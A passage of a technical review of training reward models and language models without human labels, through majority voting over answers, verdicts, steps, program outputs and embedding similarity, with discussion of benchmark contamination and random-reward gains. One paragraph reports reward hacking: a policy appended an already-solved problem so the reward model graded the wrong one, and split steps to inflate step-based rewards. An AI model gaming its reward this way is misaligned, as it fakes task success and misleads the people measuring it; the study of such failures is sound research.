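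In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used a reward model to choose the responses as well as to label them. They trained a base model on half of a human-labelled dataset. For each remaining prompt, they sampled 64 responses from the policy and held a tournament to find the best and worst, which became the chosen and rejected responses. They could then drop pairs with low confidence or improbable text. They trained the final reward model on equal parts of human and synthetic pairs.

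This improved accuracy on human preferences by up to about 2.3 percentage points, whereas doubling the human data typically adds about one. This is likely because the synthetic pairs come from the policy that the reward model will later score. Pace and colleagues also proved that if the base model's probabilities are never off by more than $\epsilon$, the best-against-worst pair is correctly labelled with probability at least $1-2\epsilon$ as the number of samples grows without limit. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, at least 80% of the labels would be correct. But the error bound has to hold for every pair, and picking the highest of 64 scores tends to select responses that the base model overrates. The largest observed cluster share is too high on average for the same reason.

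### Voting on verdicts

A *generative reward model* writes a critique of two responses and then picks the better one. Sampling it several times gives verdicts to count, without the need to group answers. This method also works for essays and conversations, where two good responses rarely match.

Voting on verdicts lacks an important advantage of voting on answers, though. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem can split the vote, but a comparison has only one wrong verdict, so every mistake counts towards it. If a model gives the right verdict 30% of the time, the majority verdict is almost always wrong, and taking more samples makes an error more likely. In the condition from Khanbayov and Kurban, $L$ is always 1, so no level of agreement guarantees a correct verdict.

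Small models often score below 50% when labelling preference pairs. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) asked five models to label pairs from three datasets. The two smallest, with about one billion parameters or fewer, scored between 48% and 50% on all three. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 89.9% on one dataset and 71.2% on another, but 47.2% on the third, where human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time. When a judge is at chance level, taking the majority of more of its verdicts does not improve accuracy.

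Galatolo and Beloucif got better labels from the models' internal activations. They trained a simple classifier on the activations for 500 labelled pairs. For the smallest model, it labelled 58%, 75% and 62% of pairs correctly on the three datasets, so that model's activations contained information about the correct labels that its verdicts did not reflect.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, used verdict votes to train the generative reward model itself, and added a memory of earlier labels:

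1. Sample eight critiques and verdicts for a pair, counting each verdict as −1 for the first response or +1 for the second, and take the average.
2. Average the pseudo-labels that the same pair received in earlier rounds.
3. Add the two averages. A positive sum makes the second response the winner, a negative sum the first, and a sum of zero gives no label.
4. Reward each verdict with +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it does not.
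5. Add 0.1 for matching verdicts whose critiques are among the most similar to the others.

Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the first response, so their average is −0.25. If three of four earlier labels favoured the second response, the memory adds +0.5. The sum is +0.25, so the second response wins despite losing the current vote. The memory thus stops one unusual round from reversing a label.

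The table gives average scores over five tests of preference judgement.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Majority of current verdicts only | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| Current verdicts and memory | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Full method, with the critique bonus | 71.0 | 73.5 |

With the memory, the pseudo-labels worked about as well as human labels. The full method's lead over human labels depends on the critique bonus, which the human-label version lacked. Without the memory, the full method fell to 70.4 on the larger model, slightly below its score without training. The pseudo-labels' accuracy rose from 80% to 91.5% during training. When Liang and colleagues removed the wrong labels and retrained, the average score barely changed, from 73.5 to 73.3.

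*ConsistRM* used human labels in one step. Before training, Liang and colleagues removed every pair on which all eight verdicts matched the human label. This took out easy pairs but kept those on which all eight verdicts were wrong. A developer without labels could not repeat this step, and the results might differ on unfiltered data.

Repeated verdicts can also share a bias. If a model tends to favour whichever response comes first, sampling it eight times with the responses in the same order will produce a large majority for the first one. Liang and colleagues tested for this by counting a judgement as correct only if it was correct in both orders. Averaged over two tests, Qwen3-4B scored 59.9% before training, 61.3% after training on human labels and 65.2% with *ConsistRM*.

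Verdict votes can be combined with other filters. Wang, Mu and colleagues (*GRAM-R2*, 2026) first trained a generative reward model on about a million labelled pairs, then ran three rounds of self-training, each on half a million unlabelled pairs. They kept the majority label from repeated predictions only if the model also gave it a high enough probability. Their eight-billion-parameter model beat an ordinary scoring model by 10.1 points on RM-Bench, a test of sensitivity to small errors and style. The experiment does not separate the effect of the vote from that of the labelled data.

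### Voting on individual steps

A *process reward model* judges each step of a solution instead of the whole. Its labels are especially expensive because someone has to check every step. *FreePRM* (2025) avoids that checking by deriving step labels from whether the final answer is right, so it still needs gold answers. It also lets the model put doubtful steps in a third category besides right and wrong.

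In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) replaced gold answers with votes. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model checked each solution 16 times, for about a million checks in all. The researchers labelled each step with the majority verdict. They then picked one check that matched the majority on every step and trained the 14-billion-parameter model to reproduce its verdicts.

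Rahman and colleagues tested the result on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. Labels from step votes scored 67.5, compared with 63.9 for labels from a single check and 66.4 for labels from a checker given the gold answer. They explain that the gold answer misled the checker, which tended to approve flawed steps when the final answer was right and reject sound ones when it was wrong. The voted labels matched their own annotations of 788 steps 89% of the time, compared with 76% for single checks. Some of the success came from using a larger checker. With a smaller, 14-billion-parameter checker, step votes scored 65.1, still well above the 61.8 for single checks.

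The trained reward models were also effective for training a policy. A seven-billion-parameter policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests when the reward model wrote out its reasoning, 44.1% when it gave only verdicts, and 43.9% when the reward came from gold answers. Rewarding the policy directly for agreeing with the majority at first worked about as well as using gold answers, but performance collapsed after 150 steps as the policy learned to repeat identical wrong answers.

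A fixed reward model prevents that collapse, but a policy can exploit other weaknesses. In early runs, the policy appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the reward model graded the wrong problem and gave full marks. When the reward depended on the fraction of correct steps, the policy split simple operations into many trivial steps. Rahman and colleagues stopped the first behavior with strict format rules, and got their best result across six tests by using only the final verdict as the reward.

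Step labels can also come from a model's probabilities, without any vote. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) insert "correct" and "incorrect" markers after the steps of a solution and measure the probability a language model assigns to them. They score several solutions together, so that each serves as an example for the next, and train a reward model to find the most plausible position of the first error. The reward model beat majority voting by up to 6.9 percentage points when choosing among 256 answers from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Agreement caused trouble here too, because the joint score could become very high simply because every solution had the same label, and they had to add a correction.

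## How well does the method work on problems with short answers?

In the most direct test of the method, Prasad and colleagues found that preference pairs labelled by vote improved an eight-billion-parameter Llama model at school mathematics almost as much as pairs labelled with correct answers did. *TTRL*, which uses the vote as a reward instead of making pairs, reports much larger gains. Some of those gains are probably inflated, because the models started from misleadingly low scores and had probably seen many of the test questions.

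### Votes compared with gold labels

Prasad and colleagues started from the base version of Llama-3 8B, because Meta may already have trained the assistant version on the correct answers. They used questions from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, added problems written by a model, and tested on separate questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent after two rounds, for a single answer and for a vote among eight sampled answers.

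| Training data | GSM8K, single | GSM8K, vote | MATH, single | MATH, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 51.8 | 14.5 | 18.2 |
| Pairs ranked by ArmoRM | 50.1 | 61.3 | 18.1 | 22.6 |
| Majority solutions only | 56.7 | 62.6 | 17.0 | 20.2 |
| Pairs labelled by vote | 63.9 | 71.1 | 19.7 | 24.6 |
| Pairs with gold labels | 64.3 | 72.6 | 20.3 | 26.9 |
| Gold labels and votes together | 66.6 | 74.8 | 20.5 | 26.9 |

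When each model gave a single answer per problem, training on vote-labelled pairs came within 0.4 points of training on gold labels on GSM8K, or about five test problems, and within 0.6 points on MATH. The gaps widened to 1.5 and 2.3 points when the final answer was chosen by voting. The paper's table shows that the first round of training raised the GSM8K score by 19.9 points and the second by 2.8, although one sentence in the paper attributes the whole 22.7-point gain to a single round.

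The experiment varies the training problems as well as the labels. In the second round on GSM8K, 5,100 of the 6,500 pairs labelled by vote came from newly written problems that were not in the training data of the gold-label model. Without these extra problems, the model trained on votes might have fallen further behind.

The third row of the table shows the older approach of Huang, Gu and colleagues, which trains only on majority solutions and discards the rest. Training on pairs scored 7.2 points higher on GSM8K and 2.8 points higher on MATH, so the rejected solutions seem worth keeping.

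Prasad and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1 8B. Training on pairs labelled by vote raised its single-answer accuracy on GSM8K from 43.1% to 64.2%, compared with 65.5% for gold labels. On MATH, accuracy rose from 15.7% to 23.2%, slightly above the 22.9% for gold labels.

A developer who has some gold labels can still use votes. In the last row of the table, gold labels supplied the pairs for the original problems and votes supplied them for the new ones. This beat gold labels alone by 2.4 points on GSM8K but by only 0.2 on MATH.

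### Votes compared with a reward model

After two rounds, pairs labelled by ArmoRM gave worse results than pairs labelled by votes, although ArmoRM should have had an advantage in mathematics because its training data included the training problems of both GSM8K and MATH. After one round on MATH, ArmoRM's pairs were slightly ahead, with 18.1% against 17.4%. ArmoRM produced 6,400 pairs in that round because a reward model can rank the responses to any problem, while the vote threshold left only 1,800.

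The difference was much larger on ZebraLogic. Prasad and colleagues started from the assistant version of Llama-3 8B, which solved 11.6% of the puzzles. One round of training on votes raised this to 17.0%, and a second raised it to 18.1%. One round on ArmoRM's pairs instead lowered it from 11.6% to 11.3%. ZebraLogic's solutions are not public, so they had no gold labels to compare against.

Voting ordered 12.3 percentage points more of the ZebraLogic pairs correctly than the reward model ArmoRM did. Prasad and colleagues explain that logic grids were unlike ArmoRM's training data. A reward model relies on training with similar solutions to recognise a good one, whereas voting only requires that the model's mistakes differ from each other. Voting suits grids particularly well because two wrong grids rarely match in every cell.

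The trained model also scored above Llama-3 70B, which solved 17.2% of the puzzles. Its lead came from the easy puzzles, where its accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. On hard puzzles it solved 2.5%, compared with 3.6% for Llama-3 70B.

### Accuracy under voting levels off

Single answers kept improving in the second round, but votes among eight samples did not. Accuracy under voting fell from 71.5% to 70.8% on GSM8K and from 25.7% to 24.7% on MATH between the first round and a third. Prasad and colleagues suggest that training had made the samples so consistent that voting helped less.

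Accuracy under voting also stayed flat in the second round when training used gold labels, at about 73% on GSM8K and 27% on MATH. With Llama-3.1 trained on votes, however, it rose from 72.0% to 75.1% on GSM8K and from 27.7% to 30.1% on MATH.

A stricter test is whether one answer from the trained model beats a vote among eight from the untrained one. If it doesn't, training has mainly removed the need to sample eight answers and vote. On GSM8K, the trained Llama-3 scores 63.9%, against 51.8% for the vote (58.8% in another of the paper's tables). On MATH, it scores 19.7% against 18.2%. The trained Llama-3.1 does worse than the vote on MATH, with 23.2% against 24.6%.

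### Using the vote as a reward on test questions

In *TTRL*, Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the unlabelled questions it would be tested on, using a vote among 64 solutions per question. The GRPO algorithm then trained the model on 32 of those solutions, raising the probability of solutions whose reward was above the average for that question and lowering the probability of those below it. Training made 10 passes through the 500 problems of MATH-500, 30 through the 83 from AMC and 80 through the 30 from AIME 2024.

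The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after training, averaged over several samples per question.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
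| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | not reported |

Nearly every model improved greatly in mathematics. The gains on GPQA-Diamond were small, and one model got worse. Several models started not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so their majority answers contained little information.

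The models also became more accurate than their own initial votes. On AMC, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training was more than 20 points above that of its original vote among 16 samples. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to recomputing the labels during training, since a better model produces better votes. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved nearly as fast as it did when trained on the correct answers to the same test questions. Good initial labels were not essential, since training worked on AIME even though only 37% of the 7B model's first majority answers were right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* looks for the reason in how label errors combine across a batch of problems.

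*TTRL* deliberately trains on the test questions because it is meant to adapt a model to the problems at hand. Its scores therefore don't show how well the trained model would do on new problems. To check this, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each benchmark and tested it on the others, where it also improved. This rules out simple overfitting to one set of questions, but the model may have mainly learned to present its answers properly, which would help on every benchmark.

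### Low starting scores

Much of the improvement may have come from how the model presented its answers. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of those at the middle level, whereas a measure of mathematical ability should be higher on the easier problems. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, so many of them were probably cut off. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy was 71.2%.

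The prompt format can also lower a model's starting score. Chat models are trained to use a *chat template*, a fixed set of markers around each message, but a raw model has not learned to use one. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 48.8% on MATH-500 with the template and 68.5% without it, averaged over 16 samples.

*TTRL* reports a starting score of 46.7% for this model on MATH-500, close to the lower figure. Measured from 68.5%, the gain would be 15 points instead of 37. The same correction reduces the gain on AMC from 33 points to 19 and on AIME 2024 from 27 to 22. These corrections are rough because the two studies used slightly different settings, but a real improvement seems to remain.

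Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most substantially understated the starting model's accuracy. In quite a few cases, the starting model, when tested properly, did better than the trained model.

### Memorised benchmarks

If a model's original training data included the test questions and their solutions, which is called *contamination*, a rise in its score may only mean that it has become better at recalling them. To check for contamination, Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often they completed the rest word for word. The table gives the results in per cent.

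| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 42.2 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 33.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, raw version | 32.0 | 41.0 | 23.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Qwen models could complete many questions from the older benchmarks but none from the two newest, which is hard to explain without memorisation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after seeing only the first 60% of each. *TTRL* reports its largest gains on the three contaminated benchmarks.

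*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that the Qwen3 models score highly on MATH-500 and AMC but very poorly on AIME 2025. This supports the same conclusion, but less strongly, because AIME problems are also much harder.

### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, even though they contain no information about which answers are right. Gold labels raised it by 29.1 points. The first version of the paper also reports gains of 27.1 points from a majority-vote reward and 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers. For this model and benchmark, then, the majority vote raised accuracy by only about six points more than random rewards did.

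A simple change of prompt could account for much of the random-reward gain. When Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B choose the most likely token at each step, dropping the chat template raised its score from 50.6% to 72.2% without any training. This 21.6-point gain is almost exactly the same as the gain from random rewards. In Wu and colleagues' own training runs, the apparent gains also largely brought the model up to the score it could already reach without the template.

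Researchers disagree about how a random reward can improve a model. Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how far training can move a token's probability from its previous value. Wu and colleagues give an example with a limit of 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, and random pushes up and down roughly cancel. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, only the lower limit takes effect, and on balance the token becomes more likely. This is a form of *sharpening*, in which training makes a model's most probable answers even more probable.

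Researchers disagree about what the sharpening brings out. Shao and colleagues found that the share of solutions in which the model wrote its reasoning as computer code rose from 65% to over 90%, and that Qwen's answers tend to be better when it reasons this way. Wu and colleagues think the sharpening mainly brings out memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) doubts that contamination explains its own results, because its training data don't appear among Qwen's listed sources, and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are.

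*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave models random rewards on prompts made of meaningless tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper concludes that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

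New problems help to separate these explanations. Wu and colleagues randomly generated arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, so no model could have seen them, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of each. Correct rewards improved it steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding the model's own wrong majority answers also brought no reliable gain, although it had raised the model's score on MATH-500. But the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses, so it was more informative than an ordinary one. Wu and colleagues did not test a normal majority-vote reward, which is right on some questions and wrong on others.

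Contamination can't explain all the gains, though. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) rewarded solutions only for their format and length, without checking the answers. Scores also rose considerably on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, and scores on the main benchmarks still rose with clipping switched off. Learning to write a well-formatted solution of suitable length can evidently raise a score on new problems.

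### Which results these concerns affect

The *TTRL* results for Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 are open to all of these objections. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, which gained 15 points on MATH-500 and nine on AMC, are more trustworthy. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the chat template hardly affected its score, random rewards did not help it, and its raw version completed few of the questions from memory. But like every model in *TTRL*, it trained on the test questions.

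Prasad and colleagues also used Llama models. They kept the training and test questions separate for GSM8K and MATH, but on ZebraLogic they trained on the test puzzles, without solutions. In their third round on GSM8K, building the pairs from test questions gave 65.4%, compared with 64.2% from training questions. On MATH the difference was 0.2 points. The difference could be larger on ZebraLogic, but it is unlikely to account for most of the 6.5-point gain there.

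Learning to present answers better could still explain part of Prasad and colleagues' results, because a raw Llama model's score also depends heavily on the prompt. They measured 15.7% on MATH for raw Llama-3.1 8B, but Wu and colleagues measured only 1.6% on MATH-500, a subset of the same problems. If training mainly taught the model how to present an answer, gold labels and votes would work about equally well, as Prasad and colleagues found.

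The threshold experiment by Prasad and colleagues suggests that the labels mattered, because the loosest threshold gave the most pairs but not the best model. If the model had learned only presentation, it should have learned at least as well from the largest set of pairs. A run with randomly labelled pairs would test this more directly. Prasad and colleagues did not include one, and Shao and colleagues now recommend such controls for reinforcement learning.

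### Results from 2026

Newer studies mostly use small models, many from the same families. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of 46 studies that trained a model with automatic rewards used Qwen, and that the models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. *JURY-RL* (2026), for instance, compares majority-vote and gold rewards on two Qwen models and a Llama model, all with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

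The results are mixed. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained five models with DPO on pairs labelled by vote, using six benchmarks in mathematics and general knowledge. Their weighted version matched or beat the best competing label-free method in 24 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. These models, too, were trained on unlabelled questions from the tests, so the comparison is more informative about which method is better than about performance on new questions.

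*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) fine-tuned a model on the solutions it generated that matched its own majority answer. On a mathematics benchmark similar to the training problems, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. It rose by 4.5 points when the solutions had to match the consensus of other models instead. In another comparison, the two methods performed about equally well, with gains of 9.0 and 8.5 points.

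*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained models for much longer with the majority-vote reward from *TTRL*. Only the run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH remained stable. Qwen2.5-1.5B got worse on science questions after a sudden rise in reward, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on MATH while its reward kept rising. In *TTRL*, the same Llama model had gained 17.7 points on MATH-500.

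## What replaces the vote for programs, translations and long texts?

Suppose a model writes ten programs to find the second-largest number in a list, or ten translations of one German sentence. Probably no two will be identical. Grouping them by exact text then gives ten clusters of one sample each, so every cluster share is 0.1 and a vote threshold discards the prompt. Exact matches are even less likely for longer outputs, because every extra word is another chance to differ.

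Researchers have found two ways around this. One is to extract something from each output that can match exactly, such as the result of running a program or the answer to a factual question. The other is to measure how similar the outputs are.

### Running programs and voting on their outputs

Two programs with different text can still do the same thing. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, therefore vote on what the programs do:

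1. Ask a language model to write test inputs for the problem.
2. Sample programs from the policy.
3. Run every program on every input, and take the most common output for each input as the expected one.
4. Score each program by the fraction of inputs on which it gives the expected output.
5. Pair a program whose score reaches a set minimum with one that scores lower by more than a set margin.

In the following example, the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list.

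| Program | [3, 1, 2] | [5, 5, 4] | [−1, −2] | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes duplicates, sorts, takes the second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 3/3 |
| Sorts without removing duplicates | 2 | 5 | −2 | 2/3 |
| Tracks the two largest numbers, starting from zero | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Most common output | 2 | 4 | −2 | |

Only the first program is correct, but the two faulty programs fail on different inputs, so the vote finds the right output for every input. Treating each program's three outputs as a single answer would produce a three-way tie. *UCoder* (2025) relies on the same assumption, that correct programs give identical outputs while incorrect ones fail in different ways.

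The assumption fails when a problem has several correct outputs. If the task is to print any shortest route between two towns, correct programs can print different routes. It also fails when most programs fail to handle the same unusual case. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) uses a similar score directly as a reward, giving credit to every output that ties for first place and none to programs that crash. According to the paper, a correct program can score low if most of the others produce the same wrong output.

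Jiao and colleagues tested their method on a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on APPS, a large collection of programming problems, and LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems.

| Training | APPS | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions by GPT-4o | 15.4 | 22.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then pairs from gold tests | 16.9 | 22.9 |
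| Fine-tuning, then pairs from voted tests | 17.4 | 23.4 |
| The same with fewer voted tests | 14.8 | 21.1 |
| Two more rounds of voted tests, with added problems | 19.1 | 24.3 |

Voted tests did slightly better than the gold tests that came with the problems, although only 63% of the voted tests had the right output. This seems to be because each problem had about ten voted tests but only five gold ones, and a faulty program is more likely to pass every test in a smaller set. Individually, the gold tests were much better. When Jiao and colleagues cut the voted tests to no more than the number of gold tests, the model did worse than before it trained on any pairs.

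A single wrong expected output does limited harm, because every correct program fails the same test. The pair is reversed only when a faulty program gives the majority's wrong outputs on enough tests to outscore a correct one.

The method used outside help. GPT-4o wrote many of the test inputs as well as the solutions for the first fine-tuning, and gold tests filtered those solutions. The run behind the paper's headline score of 24.6 on LiveCodeBench also took its first-round expected outputs from GPT-4o's programs. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) studies output voting on its own and reports significant gains in training and when choosing among finished programs.

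### Code that is hard to run

Running generated programs requires a secure environment and suitable inputs, which may not exist for a change to a large software project. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) groups programs without running them. It parses each one into a syntax tree, replaces the programmer's names for variables and functions with standard placeholders, and puts programs with identical trees in one cluster. This ignores differences in naming and layout, but it separates programs that solve a problem by different methods. In the example above, a correct program that used a loop and one that sorted the list would be in different clusters.

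Another option is to reward the model for being certain as it writes. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four such rewards in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*. Each reward uses a different measure of how strongly the model's probabilities favour particular tokens, averaged over the response. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems and compared the results with those from training on gold tests.

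The certainty rewards worked briefly. The best one reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench after 30 steps, compared with 15.4% for gold tests after 100. All four then levelled off or declined, and one had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer by step 100, while with gold tests they stayed at about 5,300. Short responses score higher on certainty whatever the problem, so the model learned to skip the reasoning that hard problems need. Its certainty also rose for both right and wrong programs, which made certainty less useful for telling them apart.

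Training on a certainty reward first did not help either. When Jin and colleagues used the self-certainty reward for 50 steps and then switched to gold tests, the model reached 15.1%, about the same as with gold tests from the start. Switching after 105 steps gave only 12.0%. They recommend finding real tests where possible and otherwise using certainty rewards only early in training.

They did not test voting, because it is hard to tell whether two programs are equivalent without running them. Voting on programs' outputs may avoid this failure, since a program can't win votes just by being short.

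### Average similarity for translations and summaries

A translation has no output to run. *Semantic Voting* instead scores each response by its average similarity to the others, measured with embeddings. It first draws 64 responses, clusters their embeddings and keeps only the largest cluster, $C$, to remove off-topic responses. Each remaining response $a_j$ then gets the score

$$S(a_j) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{k \neq j} \text{sim}(a_j, a_k)$$

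where sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, for training with DPO.

Suppose the cluster contains three translations of a German phrase: "Facepalm and sink into the ground", "Facepalm and sink to the ground" and "Flop and sink into the ground". The first has a similarity of 0.9 to the second and 0.8 to the third, and the second and third have a similarity of 0.6. The scores are then 0.57, 0.50 and 0.47, so the first translation becomes the chosen response and the third becomes the rejected one.

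Both responses in a pair come from the largest cluster, whereas Prasad and colleagues took the rejected response from the smallest. *Semantic Voting* reports much worse results from pairing the largest cluster with the smallest and ignoring similarity. The smallest cluster probably contains mostly off-topic text, which teaches the model little about translating well.

The table averages BLEU scores for six models trained on passages in four languages, without reference translations, and tested on the same passages. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The table also shows two alternatives, in which the model grades its own responses or prefers those it was most certain about.

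| Model | Before | Average similarity | Own grades | Own certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 15.1 | 18.4 | 4.0 | 18.5 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 18.2 | 20.0 | 18.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 17.9 | 20.0 | 19.3 | 13.4 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 3.6 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 7.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 21.9 | 22.3 | 16.4 | 10.9 |

Average similarity was the safest method. It raised BLEU for all 24 combinations of model and language, and a separate learned measure of translation quality rose in 23 and stayed the same in one. The other two methods sometimes did better but could also ruin a model. The strongest model gained only half a point, however.

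Results on summaries were more mixed. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen model improved clearly on news and medical summaries, but the largest Llama model hardly changed. On medical summaries, both models had more word overlap with human summaries when rewarded for certainty than when rewarded for average similarity.

Some of the improvement for weak models may come from formatting. The models had to put their answers in a marked box, and an answer outside it could score zero. In a variant that used wrongly formatted responses as the rejected side, the smallest Llama model's average BLEU rose further, from 5.1 to 6.9, while the smallest Qwen model's fell from 18.4 to 15.7.

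The gains partly carried over to older translation tests that the models had not trained on. The smallest Qwen model's score rose from 18.6 to 20.9 and the smallest Llama model's from 7.3 to 8.2, although the Llama model got worse at French.

Building the pairs took between 0.1% and 5% of the time the other two methods needed, because a small embedding model does the scoring, which takes no longer for a larger policy. The policy still has to write many responses per prompt, and the researchers recommend at least 32.

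### Reversing the pairs

Since random rewards can raise some models' mathematics scores, a gain alone doesn't show that a label contains information. To test their labels, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in every pair and trained again. In nearly all cases the model became worse than before training, so the direction of the pairs evidently matters. Every response in the pairs was correctly formatted, so a gain that came only from practice with the format would probably have remained after the swap. The researchers didn't train on randomly ordered pairs, which would have been closer to the random-reward experiments.

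Each score still carries little information. The researchers compared the similarity ranking with the ranking from the learned quality measure using Kendall's tau, which is the fraction of response pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the fraction they order differently. Tau ranged from 0.10 to 0.24 across two models and four languages, so the rankings agreed on only 55% to 62% of pairs. Training uses just the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for each prompt, which are probably easier to order correctly than two responses from the middle.

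### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Translation researchers have long used this kind of score to choose an output. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding* selects the response with the highest average usefulness if any of the other samples might be the right one. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) gives the standard estimate from $M$ samples:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} u(y_j, y)$$

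The utility $u$ measures how good $y$ would be if $y_j$ were the correct translation, usually using a similarity measure such as BLEU. According to *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), the method came from speech recognition and earlier translation systems, and one can think of it as choosing a consensus translation.

The formula reduces to majority voting if $u$ is 1 when two answers mean the same thing and 0 when they don't, because the average for a response is then its cluster's share of the answers. With cosine similarity as $u$, the formula selects the response that *Semantic Voting* uses as the chosen one in each pair. Average similarity gives partial credit to answers that nearly match, which a vote counts as completely different.

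Training on these scores isn't new either. *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2023) uses them to rank translations for DPO, so that the trained model can write good translations without sampling and comparing many. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) trains a system that marks errors in translations, and pairs the highest-scoring output with the lowest for the same reason. *Semantic Voting* adds the clustering filter and uses a general embedding model as the utility.

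### Splitting long texts into claims

Average similarity is a poor check on facts, since two biographies can be almost identical except for a date of birth. Tian and colleagues instead take a vote on each claim in a text. GPT-3.5 lists the claims and writes a question about each one, and a seven-billion-parameter Llama model answers each question 20 times. A program groups answers that contain the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the". A claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, and a text's score is the average over its claims. Every two texts on the same prompt with different average scores form a pair.

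The questions have to be precise. GPT-3.5 should turn the claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello into the question of which instrument he plays. If the question were only what he plays, half the answers might be "cello" and half "basketball", and the claim would get a low score only because the question was ambiguous.

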